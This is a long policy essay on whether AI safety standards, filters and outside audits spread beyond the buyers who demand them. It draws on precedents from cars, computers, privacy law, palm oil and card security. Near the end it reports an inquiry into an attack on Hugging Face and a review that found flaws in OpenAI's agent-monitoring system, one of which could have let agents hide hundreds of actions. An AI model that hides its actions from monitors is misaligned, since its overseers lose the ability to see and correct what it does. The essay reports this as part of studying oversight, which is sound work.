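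- OpenAI launched Dots, an agent that carries out tasks on its own virtual computer, in September 2026 and extended it to the same European countries in December. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) says that only subscribers in the United States can use ChatGPT Wallet to authorise the agent's purchases.

Both companies could leave out a whole region, and OpenAI could also switch off a single function there. A developer facing a European safety requirement could do the same while it prepared to comply. Neither case shows that a safety rule caused the delay, because payment systems, privacy law or a wish to start with a smaller group could explain it equally well.

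Offering different versions takes more work when the difference lies deeper in the software. Apple had always required iPhone browsers to use its own engine, WebKit, to load and display web pages. After the Digital Markets Act (DMA) came in, Apple let browser makers use their own engines, but only in the EU. Shivam, in *Why Mozilla wants EU to challenge Apple's iPhone browser restrictions*, reports Mozilla's complaint that it can't just update Firefox to use the engine it has on other devices. Under Apple's conditions, Mozilla would have to develop and distribute a separate app, and users would have to download it and move their bookmarks, passwords and history by hand.

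Mozilla wants the Commission to act against Apple, so it has reason to stress these difficulties, but they are a good example of *D*. Apple confined the change to the EU and left Mozilla with most of the cost of maintaining two versions. Similarly, if a frontier developer sold differently trained models in Europe and the United States, a software firm that built its product on both would have to test it twice, and might press the developer to offer only one.

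### One model sold with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic already sells a frontier model with different safeguards for different customers. It released the first pair of these products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. When someone asks Fable 5 certain questions about hacking, biology or chemistry, the system sends those questions to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure.

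Anthropic could vary the safeguards without training a second model because they are separate from the weights. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic describes them as a configuration overlay, which its systems apply when the model runs. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, also have identical weights. Anthropic vets people and organisations before giving them Mythos 5.1, through a programme for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity that had not yet started at launch. It also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, a tool that looks for flaws in software and suggests fixes. All Enterprise customers can use the tool, even those without direct access to Mythos 5.1.

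Here the ordinary version is the strict one, and a minority of customers gets fewer restrictions. A demanding buyer usually wants the reverse, a version stricter than the ordinary one. The same technique would work for that too, since Anthropic could apply a stricter filter to one bank or one country without changing the model's weights. It would also cost less than the first time, because Anthropic has already built the systems for sorting customers. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly expected companies that already sell different versions to be more likely to respond to new rules by making another version.

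The arrangement also shows that splitting can sometimes help a strict standard spread. Anthropic set Fable 5's safeguards cautiously, and they sometimes block harmless requests. But they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most customers lose little. Those who would lose a lot, such as a firm searching a power company's software for flaws, can apply for Mythos. If Anthropic had to choose one setting for everybody, these firms would press it to loosen the safeguards, and criminals could use the looser version too.

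An outside assessor's findings about one product apply to the other only if she tests something the two share. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 contributed to Anthropic's judgment that the model is still well below the company's human researchers and engineers. This finding concerns what the weights can do, so it is also relevant to Fable 5.1. Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical way around Fable 5.1's safeguards, but a buyer can learn very little about Mythos 5.1 from that result because Mythos 5.1 lacks some of those safeguards. A certificate for "the model" would therefore be ambiguous unless it named the version and its settings.

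### Where common requirements fit

Laws and contracts usually combine requirements of several kinds, so a developer may apply part of a standard worldwide and keep the rest local.

| What the developer must change | Typical requirements | What other buyers are likely to get |
|---|---|---|
| Access rules and filters | Notices that the user is talking to an AI; blocks on dangerous requests; identity checks; human review of answers; a waiting period before launch | Often nothing, unless the measure costs less than sorting the customers |
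| Training | More representative data; resistance to unexpected inputs; refusals trained into the model | The same model if compliance is cheap, otherwise probably the old one |
| Company practices | Protection of the weights; release decisions; tests of internal models; incident handling; clear responsibility for risk | The same protection, if the developer accepts the requirement at all |

Outside testing belongs in more than one row, because a test of what the weights can do covers every product that uses them, while a test of a filter covers only the customers who have that filter. The developer can also choose a different launch date for each region and decide who sees the results. Anthropic uses outside evaluators under its compliance framework and lets them test versions of the model with and without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A buyer in Brazil benefits somewhat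 if Anthropic acts on the results, even when the evaluators never tested the filters in Portuguese.

An audit of the whole company is harder to confine, but the developer can limit it by negotiating what the auditor examines. For example, a management-system certificate deals with company practices, but AWS's first one covered only four of its AI services. A bank that wants its audit to protect other customers too should ask for one that includes the teams that train the model and guard its weights. This will be harder to get than a certificate for the service the bank buys, because the developer would have to change its practices for all customers to satisfy one.

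## What happened when a minority of buyers demanded standards in other industries

People who expect AI standards to spread often cite California's car emission rules or European privacy law as precedents. Sceptics can point to palm oil, since companies in Europe and North America have asked for certified oil for about two decades and most of the world's supply is still uncertified. A fair comparison has to consider how each standard spread as well as how far, because some of the best-known successes did not happen the way people usually assume.

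### How California's car rules reached other states

California adopted the first American tailpipe standards, for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, in 1966, according to a timeline by CARB (2026), the state's air regulator. A 1967 federal law allowed the state a waiver to set and enforce its own standards for new vehicles. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* explains that Congress made this exception because California's unusual circumstances justified stricter rules, and that some members also saw the state as a place to test new control devices.

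CARB's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022) puts California's share of new light vehicles sold in the United States at 11.0%. Carmakers complied with the state's standards to keep those sales, but for years many of them built two versions of their cars, one with extra pollution controls for California and one for the rest of the country, which the industry called a "49-state" car. Varying the exhaust system and engine settings cost less than fitting the Californian equipment to every car in the country.

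The phrase "California effect" is therefore a little misleading. David Vogel, the political scientist usually credited with coining it, described companies that already had to meet a strict standard in one place and then lobbied for similar rules elsewhere. As Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects*, Vogel never claimed that California's rules made carmakers redesign the cars they sold in other states.

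Most of the spread came from other states copying the rules into law. Since 1977, federal law has let other states adopt California's standards, but only if they copy the standards exactly, so a carmaker never has to build a third version. New York began applying California's low-emission rules with 1993 models and Massachusetts with 1995 models. Vermont, Maine and Pennsylvania had followed by 2001. By CARB's sales figures, those five states and California together account for 23.8% of the national market, more than twice California's own share. By 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the standards. California estimates that, together with these states, it accounted for more than 40% of new light-vehicle registrations in 2023.

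Sometimes the federal government followed a state's standards too. In 2004 California adopted a rule requiring new cars to emit 22% less greenhouse gas than 2002 vehicles by the 2012 model year, and 30% less by 2016. Other states adopted it too. In 2012 California set standards for 2017 to 2025 models, and ACEEE's *Tailpipe Emission Standards* reports that federal standards then aligned with them. Once the limits were the same everywhere, carmakers had no reason to sell a dirtier version in other states. But California kept a separate programme that required rising production of plug-in and fuel-cell vehicles, so part of its demand stayed regional.

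The federal government could also take away California's power to set its own emissions rules. In June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions revoking three of the state's waivers, including the one behind its plan to end sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and California sued. The state had led the country on emissions for nearly 60 years, but it had always needed federal permission. American states that regulate AI are weaker in one respect, because no federal law gives them a protected right to set stricter rules or explicitly allows other states to copy them.

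### What federal computer purchases changed

Energy Star spread much faster. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the programme for computers in June 1992. Computer systems then used about 5% of the commercial sector's electricity, according to *Energy Star Computers*, a conference paper from that year. Manufacturers that signed an agreement to make their machines more efficient could use the agency's logo. The main requirement was that a computer switch itself to a low-power state of 30 watts or less when nobody was using it.

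On 21 April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that met the standard. The order, *Requiring Agencies To Purchase Energy Efficient Computer Equipment* (Federal Register, 1993), calls the federal government the largest purchaser of computer equipment in the world, though its purchases were a minority of the market. According to the EPA, by the end of 1994 manufacturers offered more than 2,000 qualifying models and every major manufacturer was taking part.

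The agency says the order significantly increased supply. That seems likely, but the order probably wasn't the only cause. *Asleep on the job*, an article from about the same time, reports that the EPA had persuaded 18 firms, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, to join the voluntary programme. Some of the 2,000 models might therefore have appeared without the order, though we can't know how many.

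The standard was also very easy to extend to other customers. A sleep mode made the computer no worse for private buyers and cut their electricity bills. A manufacturer that had designed the feature for its government machines would have gained almost nothing by removing it from the rest. In the simple model of a developer's choice between one standard and two, this standard has a very low cost per sale.

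### Whether public buyers change what private buyers do

A study of green buildings gives better evidence that government purchases can influence private ones, because it has a comparison group. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) looked at Californian cities that required their own new public buildings to meet an environmental standard. Most of these policies specified LEED, a private certificate based on points for features such as water efficiency and better materials. Simcoe and Toffel asked whether private developers in those cities also sought the certificate more often, even though the policies didn't apply to them.

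Their data covered 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. The cities with such policies were larger, richer and more environmentally minded than the rest, so Simcoe and Toffel matched 26 of them with 180 others that had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Priuses among registered vehicles, a rough measure of how green the residents were. The matched groups also looked alike on income, education and other traits they had not matched on.

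Each year that a city had a green purchasing policy added about 2.1 private buildings registered for LEED, or roughly 30% of the matched sample's average of 7.4. Neighbouring cities also had more private registrations than their own matched controls, by about 12% of the average. Favourable treatment by local planning officials can't easily explain the difference in the neighbouring cities, because they had no such policy.

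The 30% figure is less certain than it looks. When Simcoe and Toffel compared the same cities before and after the policies, the increase was statistically significant for the larger group of neighbours but not for the cities that adopted the policies. Matching also can't remove differences that nobody measured. An earlier version of the study, which NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings* summarises, found that LEED spread nearly twice as fast in cities with a policy, so the estimate later shrank considerably.

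The mechanism is more interesting for AI than the exact number. Architects and contractors may not want to learn a new standard until they see demand for it, and developers may not want to build to it until they can find people who know how. A city that promises to buy buildings that meet the standard gives both sides a reason to start. Simcoe and Toffel found that more building professionals passed the LEED examination in and around cities with these policies. They also estimated that more professionals led to more private registrations, and that each private registration produced about three more professionals. The evidence fit two other explanations less well. The policies did not have more effect in greener cities, as they should have if they had mainly made people aware of LEED. Nor was the effect weaker in big cities that already had plenty of competition, as it should have been if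 the policies had worked by making suppliers cheaper.

Government purchases of AI could in the same way pay for assessors to learn the work before most private customers ask for it. But private developers had an extra reason to adopt the LEED standard. Studies that Simcoe and Toffel cite found that LEED buildings earn 3–5% more rent, while the paperwork and extra design work cost roughly $30,000 for a typical project. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where the government buys little, where the standard is already mature, or where sellers gain few direct benefits from it. They also did not measure whether the additional LEED buildings helped the environment.

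They also mention the risk that if a purchasing rule has a sharp cut-off, suppliers may aim just above it, including some that would otherwise have done better. This applies quite well to AI assurance, where a government that asked for an AAL-1 audit could end up with more developers getting audits but fewer getting thorough ones.

### What European privacy law did for people outside Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest precedent for the AI Act, and the evidence about it is mixed. The law, which took effect on 25 May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It applies if either the company or the user is in the EU, so it doesn't cover an American company serving a user in the US.

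Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, tested whether websites outside the law's reach changed anyway. They followed 110,706 sites from a year before the law took effect until six months after. When a page loads, it often sends requests to other companies' servers, for example to fetch an advertisement or count visitors, and those companies can use the requests to collect personal data. Peukert and colleagues counted how many outside domains each site contacted and how many of those domains placed a cookie, a small file that lets a company recognise the same visitor later.

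About 62% of the sites were outside the EU and seemed to serve nobody in it. Even these sites contacted fewer third-party domains right after the law took effect. But the long upward trend then resumed, and sites outside the EU returned to their old level sooner than European ones. The drop in cookies lasted longer. Among European sites with European visitors, the average number of domains placing cookies fell by about 6% between the two periods, from 6.96 to 6.53. Among sites the law did not cover, it fell by less than 2%, from 6.54 to 6.42. These raw averages don't account for the earlier trend, but they suggest that the law had a fairly small effect abroad.

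The cost of running two systems may not explain even that effect. Peukert and colleagues stress that companies outside the EU were very unsure whether the law applied to them, so a site could have removed a tracker because it feared a fine rather than because one standard was cheaper. The researchers also had to infer each site's audience from its web address, language and incomplete traffic data, so some of the sites they placed outside the law's reach may have been within it. Finally, they ruled out several other explanations for the timing, but they acknowledge that having no unaffected group of websites for comparison limits what they can say about cause.

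Frankenreiter studied what companies promised their users and found that the GDPR's protections spread much less to people outside the EU. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. Many American services changed their policies because of the GDPR, but only a small minority gave all their users a policy that complied with it. Most of the services that made changes took active steps to withhold at least some of the new protections from Americans.

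Many people in the industry had expected otherwise. AdExchanger's *The GDPR Effect Will Reverberate Way Beyond Europe* quoted a technology executive in 2018 as saying that global companies would take the most difficult standard "and just deploy that across the board". Many firms do use a single privacy policy on both sides of the Atlantic, but that policy can still give Europeans rights that it denies to others. Legal promises are among the easiest things to vary by region, because a company only has to add a paragraph headed "for users in the EU".

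The two studies can both be right, because Peukert and colleagues measured what websites did, while Frankenreiter measured what companies bound themselves to do. A site might drop a tracker for everyone because that is simpler to program, but offer only Europeans the right to have their data deleted.

Facebook also showed opt-in privacy notices to users worldwide in 2018, before the GDPR took effect. That same spring, Reuters reported that Facebook was changing its terms for about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America. These users had contracts with Facebook's Irish subsidiary, which brought them under European law. The new terms moved their contracts to the parent company in California. Only about 17% of Facebook's users were European at the time, so the change greatly reduced the number of people who could claim rights under the GDPR.

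Facebook said that it would offer the same privacy protections everywhere, so a user in Nigeria might have noticed no difference. But she could no longer rely on the Irish regulator, and Facebook could later withdraw her protections without breaking European law. An AI developer could similarly have outsiders test the one model it sells everywhere, but promise only the EU that it will continue the testing.

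### Why certified palm oil stayed a minority product

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, or RSPO, certifies plantations that meet rules on matters such as protecting forests and treating workers properly. Growers, manufacturers, retailers and campaign groups founded it in 2004. Its members reported the following for 2024:

| | Amount or share |
|---|---|
| Certified output | 16.2 million tonnes, 20.1% of world production |
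| Oil that buyers used as certified | 10.1 million tonnes, 13.1% of world consumption |
| Certified share in Europe (without biofuels) and in North America | More than 90% |
| Certified share in China | 11.7%, about 550,000 tonnes |

Buyers in Europe and North America have therefore got nearly all the certified oil they asked for but have changed rather little elsewhere. RSPO's *Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil impacts report 2014* reported that certified oil made up 18% of world production, so its share grew by only about two percentage points in ten years.

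Growers could sell more certified palm oil than their customers want. Of the 16.2 million tonnes certified in 2024, 10.1 million (62%) were sold as RSPO-certified. Most of the rest presumably went into ordinary products or to buyers under other certification schemes. RSPO (2026) announced that 16.2 million tonnes "were sold" in 2025, but this matches the certified output for 2024, so it probably doesn't mean that the gap between supply and demand has closed.

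If China's 550,000 certified tonnes are 11.7% of its consumption, it uses about 4.7 million tonnes a year. Raising the certified share to 90% would add about 3.7 million tonnes of demand and bring the world total for certified tonnes to 13.8 million, still less than the certified amount growers already produce.

Palm oil is easy to divide between buyers. A processor can keep certified oil separate throughout the supply chain, or mix it with other oil and record how much of each it buys and sells. A manufacturer can also buy ordinary oil along with credits that pay a certified grower somewhere else. In 2024 the Dutch food industry processed about 435,000 tonnes of palm oil, of which 83.5% was certified, according to Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *Share of sustainable palm oil rises to 83.5 percent*. The companies could have bought only certified oil, but they also used uncertified oil, mainly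 in products for export outside Europe, where few customers ask for certification.

Certified oil also usually costs more, whereas kosher soft drinks became standard partly because they cost hardly anything extra. A manufacturer that gives certified oil to customers who haven't asked for it pays extra for a difference they can't taste.

### How card companies made shops protect card numbers

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) spread because the companies that control the main international card networks demanded it. In 2004 Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and the Japanese company JCB replaced their separate security programmes with a common standard for any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. Its requirements include encrypting card numbers, restricting who can see them and testing the systems that hold them. In 2006 the five companies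 set up a joint council to maintain the standard.

A card network usually deals with shops through the banks that process their card payments. It sets rules for those banks, and each bank writes the security standard into its contracts with shops. If a shop doesn't comply, the bank can charge it more, pass on a fine from the network or eventually stop handling its card payments. The largest merchants, with more than six million transactions a year on a network, usually need a formal annual assessment. Most small shops fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

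The card networks required shops to meet their data security standard because they wanted to limit fraud and keep people's trust in cards. Shops had to comply to keep accepting cards. A restaurant that refused could take only cash and would lose customers to its competitors. Consumer demand can't explain the standard's spread, since few shoppers have ever asked whether a shop meets it. Some legislators later backed the private rule with law. Nevada, for example, has required businesses that accept cards to comply with it since 2010.

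Even under this much pressure, companies found ways to keep some of their systems outside the standard. It covers the systems that handle card data and those connected to them, so a hotel can put its card terminals on a separate network and leave its other computers out of the assessment. A small online shop can send customers to a payment company's page and never handle card numbers itself. This is often good for security, because it leaves the data with specialists. But as a result, a standard that nearly every shop in the world must meet may cover only a small part of each shop's computer systems.

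### The cases side by side

| Case | Share of the demanding side | Could sellers divide? | Cost to everyone else | Control of a point sellers must pass | How far it spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California cars | 11% of US sales; over 40% with the states that copied some rules | Yes, and for years they did | Moderate; cleaner cars cost more to build | Yes, but only for sales in those states | Widely, mostly through law |
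| Energy Star computers | A minority, though the largest single buyer | Yes, but they had little reason to | Almost none; lower electricity bills | No | To all major manufacturers within about 20 months |
| GDPR | Europeans were about 17% of Facebook's users | Yes, especially in legal terms | Some lost data and advertising income for companies | Yes, for the European market | Partly in practice, much less in legal promises |
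| Certified palm oil | 13% of world consumption | Yes, even within one country | A higher price | No | To 20% of output, with little change in ten years |
| Card security | Five companies, few of whose cardholders asked for it | Partly, by isolating card systems | Paid by shops and probably passed on | Yes, almost worldwide | To nearly every business that takes cards |

The market share of those demanding a standard explains little of the difference in how far it spread. California and the buyers of certified palm oil had similar shares, yet California's rules spread much further. Sellers' ability to make separate products for different customers wasn't decisive either, because they could have done so in every case, though computer makers had no reason to. The cost to other customers and whether somebody can block a seller that refuses to comply seem to matter more.

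Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. California also had two advantages that don't fit into the table. Other states had a legal right to copy its rules, and the rule against a third version gave carmakers some reason to accept the copying. A buyer of certified palm oil in Amsterdam has no comparable way to turn its preference into a rule that applies in Shanghai.

### Which precedents frontier AI resembles

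The management-system certificate is the closest match to Energy Star. Both are cheap to extend to every customer, so the certificate's spread is weak evidence of how widely a costly standard would be adopted.

Outside testing of frontier models resembles green building in the early 2000s. Few people are qualified to do it, and testing firms have little reason to train more until customers commit. Governments could help by buying early and consistently. But the result in green building also depended on higher rents, and a developer can't yet count on charging more for an audited model.

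The GDPR is probably the best guide to how the EU's Code of Practice will affect customers outside Europe. Developers may well apply an inconvenient technical change everywhere while limiting their formal duties, such as the promise not to retaliate against evaluators, to Europe. Customers elsewhere would then get some of the benefit but could not insist on keeping it. The GDPR also gives some reason to expect that uncertainty about where European rules apply will make companies cautious abroad, at least until lawyers have worked out the exact limits.

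Palm oil shows what could happen if buyers in most of the world can choose cheaper models that nobody has assessed, including open ones. But the comparison is too pessimistic in one way, because growing one tonne of oil responsibly does not improve the next tonne, whereas a developer that fixes a fault in a model's weights can give the better weights to every customer. A filter can still be limited to European accounts, just as certified oil can be kept in separate tanks.

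AI has no exact counterpart to the card networks. The American government came closest when it stopped sales of Claude Fable 5 with one letter, but it set no standard for Anthropic to meet. The large cloud platforms could also refuse to host any model without an outside assessment, and many businesses reach frontier models through them. However, the card companies didn't own the shops they policed, while Google develops its own models, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested heavily in OpenAI and Anthropic. A platform that imposed a strict audit could delay its own products. Some developers could also avoid the platforms, because they have their own data centres and sell directly to customers.

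### Few sellers and fast products

The small number of frontier developers makes all these comparisons less reliable. A few companies can agree on a standard quickly, as the computer makers did, and a thorough audit of six developers would cover much of the industry, without the need to persuade thousands of growers. But fewer sellers also means less competition for each demanding customer. If California banned one manufacturer's car, its residents could still buy plenty of others, while a bank that insists on a thorough audit has few frontier models to choose from. Shops had little power over the card networks because there were many shops and few networks, and buyers of frontier AI also face only a few sellers.

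New AI models also come out faster than these standards spread. California's standards had decades to spread, and carmakers usually knew the rules years before a new model went on sale. Energy Star took about 20 months to spread after the federal order. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. At that rate it would release six or seven versions in 20 months, so an assessment of one version would be out of date well before the standard had spread to every developer. A standard for company practices, such as how a developer protects its weights or decides on releases, would stay current for longer. The EPA handled a milder form of this problem by repeatedly tightening the Energy Star limits, but those limits always applied to a simple quantity.

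Anyone with the right equipment could measure a computer's power use or the carbon monoxide in a car's exhaust. Audits of frontier AI have no agreed measure of that kind. Before an AI standard can spread by being copied, as California's did, someone has to write one precise enough to copy.

### Why famous cases exaggerate the odds

People remember demands that changed an industry and tend to forget the rest. Suppose buyers in different industries make 100 demands for stricter standards, and ten of those standards spread throughout their industries. If researchers write about eight of the ten successes and only two of the 90 failures, someone who reads all ten accounts will think such demands work 80% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

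The numbers are invented, but people have made the same mistake about the GDPR. In 2018 Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere, and commentators treated this as proof that European rules had become the world's rules. Frankenreiter, summarising his research for ProMarket, calls the two companies' decisions "outliers, not the norm". He also found that most earlier evidence for such effects was anecdotal.

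All five cases here are well known, and even the disappointing one, certified palm oil, grew into a scheme with thousands of members. Standards that a few buyers demanded and then dropped within a year or two leave hardly any record, so a demand for AI audits is probably less likely to spread than a count of these cases would suggest. A fairer estimate would start from a complete list of the demands buyers made in some past year, regardless of how they turned out, and follow each one. Frankenreiter did roughly this by tracking hundreds of websites from before the GDPR took effect, and he found a much smaller effect than the famous examples had led people to expect.

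## Whether the certificates that spread change what developers do

A standard can spread to every developer because it requires very little of them. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has spread for this reason, and audits of frontier developers could too. If several assessors can issue the certificate that a bank or a state asks for, a developer can pick the assessor that is easiest to satisfy. The number of certificates would then grow without developers changing what they do.

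### Why competing assessors may go easy on developers

Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects competing assessors to put speed and low cost ahead of safety in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. He mainly compares them to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to grade them. If someone at the agency thought a package didn't deserve the top grade, AAA, the bank could take it to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused lost fees immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and were too small to threaten an agency's survival. The agencies had government approval, as licensed AI assessors would.

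The risk of losing their reputation should restrain assessors, and sometimes it does. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, lost its customers after Enron's fraud came to light. But Scholl notes that governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms, because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000.

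Scholl also doubts that buyers will insist on strict assessors. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire inspection because she doesn't want it to burn down. A company buying AI may prefer a developer with a lenient assessor, because that developer can spend more on features and much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people.

### Whether licensing removes the incentive

Scholl was answering Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under Fathom's scheme, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses IVOs to check for them. A developer that opts in must get a certificate from an IVO and receives partial protection from lawsuits in return. An IVO that fails to secure the outcomes can lose its licence.

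Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar system in 2023, in which private regulators could also impose meaningful penalties on developers. Scholl thinks Fathom's version is weaker without this power, because an IVO can punish a developer only by dropping it as a client and losing the income.

Freedman acknowledged to CNBC (2026) that evaluators who depend on the laboratories for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff" if the government didn't oversee them. He and Scholl disagree about whether the threat of losing a licence is enough to prevent this.

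An example with invented figures shows when the threat of losing its licence would keep an assessor honest. Suppose the assessor makes a profit of $300,000 a year from each of five developers. One of them deserves to fail its audit, but will switch to a rival if it does. Failing it costs the assessor $300,000 a year, while passing it risks the licence and the whole $1.5 million a year. If the government revokes the licence at once, the assessor makes more money by failing the developer as long as the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If the government takes ten years to act, and the assessor discounts future money at 10% a year, the chance has to be above about 52%.

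The threat of losing the licence is also weaker for assessors with fewer clients. An assessor with two clients is better off being honest only if the chance of getting caught is at least 50%, even if the punishment is immediate. With a single client the threat has no effect, because losing the licence costs no more than losing the client. There are few frontier developers, so many of their assessors will have only one or two such clients.

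Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee auditors. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends that such bodies regularly test assessors' competence, keep public registers, handle complaints and whistleblowing, and publish the results of disciplinary cases. These measures would make it more likely that someone catches a lax assessor, but clients could still drop an assessor for being strict.

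Removing the incentive means taking the choice of assessor, the payment, or both away from the developer.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Can a strict assessor lose work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | Developer | Developer | Yes |
| Licensed IVOs | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer | Yes, though a lax one can lose its licence |
| Body overseeing auditors | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Yes, though the body can discipline a lax one |
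| Pooled funding | Depends on the scheme | A common fund | Yes, if the developer still chooses |
| Pooled funding and random assignment | Chance | A common fund | No, unless the developer can withhold access |

Scholl objects to random assignment too. Fathom expects IVOs to compete for clients by developing better tests, and an IVO that gets its clients by lottery can't win more of them that way. But a fund could pay for research on tests separately, and competition does little for safety if assessors compete to be lenient.

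### What older certificates and audits achieved

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested what happens when factories no longer choose and pay their own auditors. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and 473 industrial plants, each of which normally hired an auditor to measure its pollution and report to the regulator. For about half the plants, picked at random, the researchers assigned the auditor by lottery, paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

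Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. In the reformed group, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The better audits also led these plants to reduce their pollution.

The experiment supports Scholl's account of the problem but also suggests that the problem can be fixed. It changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the lottery would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Its method would also be harder to apply to AI, because two competent assessors may disagree about how to measure a model's willingness to deceive, whereas an engineer can measure the same chimney twice and compare the numbers. A second team could still rerun a sample of the first team's tests.

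The evidence on management-system certificates is more encouraging than their reputation suggests. ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to have a system for managing its effects on the environment but sets no limit on its emissions. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) compared more than 3,000 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and found that those with the certificate complied better with government regulations.

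Careful managers may be more likely to apply for the certificate. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this statistically, but such corrections are never complete. The facilities also had legal limits to meet and government inspectors to enforce them, so there was a definite target for a better management system. A frontier developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mostly sets its own limits, and its management system could work perfectly even if those limits were too loose.

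### Who pays the assessors of frontier AI

The best-known assessors of frontier models are nonprofits, which makes them less like the rating agencies than Scholl's comparison implies. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to CNBC. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. Money was tighter at Apollo Research when it published its *18 Month Update* (2024). It was still looking for philanthropists who would commit seven-figure sums every year, and fundraising took up a lot of its leaders' time.

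Commercial assessors are also growing. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced $40 million in new funding. Anthropic directly pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluation work by Accenture's AI business, Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A critical report by Faculty could therefore upset a partner of its parent company.

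Evaluators published an open letter arguing that assessors who work inside a laboratory shouldn't have other significant business with it. Anthropic seems to recognise the problem. It defended paying Accenture by saying the work was urgent, but said money for evaluation should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

An assessor that takes no money from developers still depends on them for access. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's auditor bills, asking what evaluators avoid saying so that developers will give them access again. Pooled funding wouldn't solve this, because a developer could still deny access to an assessor whose last report it disliked.

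In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) would call an assessment second-party if the assessor has a contract with the company, and reserve "third-party" for reviewers without one, such as those a government might appoint. By their stricter definition, most of the outside assessments that developers announced in 2026 were second-party.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

METR's inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face shows how an assessor can depend on a developer even without taking a fee from it. OpenAI brought in three researchers, two of them from METR, and METR said it accepted no payment. But *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of model credits that OpenAI supplied free. The researchers used them to run a model from the same family as those in the attack.

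They needed the model because they had far more records than three people could read. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents and acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident. A model from the same family as the models under investigation might also overlook the same things, though nobody has shown that this happened.

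The credits probably gave OpenAI little influence. They were worth less than 1% of the money METR had just raised, so METR could have bought its own. But METR could not buy the days on site or the internal records, which only OpenAI could provide.

The researchers nevertheless published a detailed and embarrassing account of the attack. An assessor that depends on a developer can still write a critical report, at least when it has other funding and the incident is already public. A problem that only the developer and the assessor know about would be a harder test of the assessor's candor.

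METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, were also examining OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents that summer. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using. This is good evidence that an outside check can change what a developer does, even without a certificate.

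Outsiders can verify very little of it, though. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information and could not independently disclose where it had done so. They also hadn't confirmed that the fixes worked.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators and what they have delivered

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Anthropic has come much closer to keeping the promise. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. OpenAI named its four assessors a month later, and the terms for Apollo Research are the most detailed.

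| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
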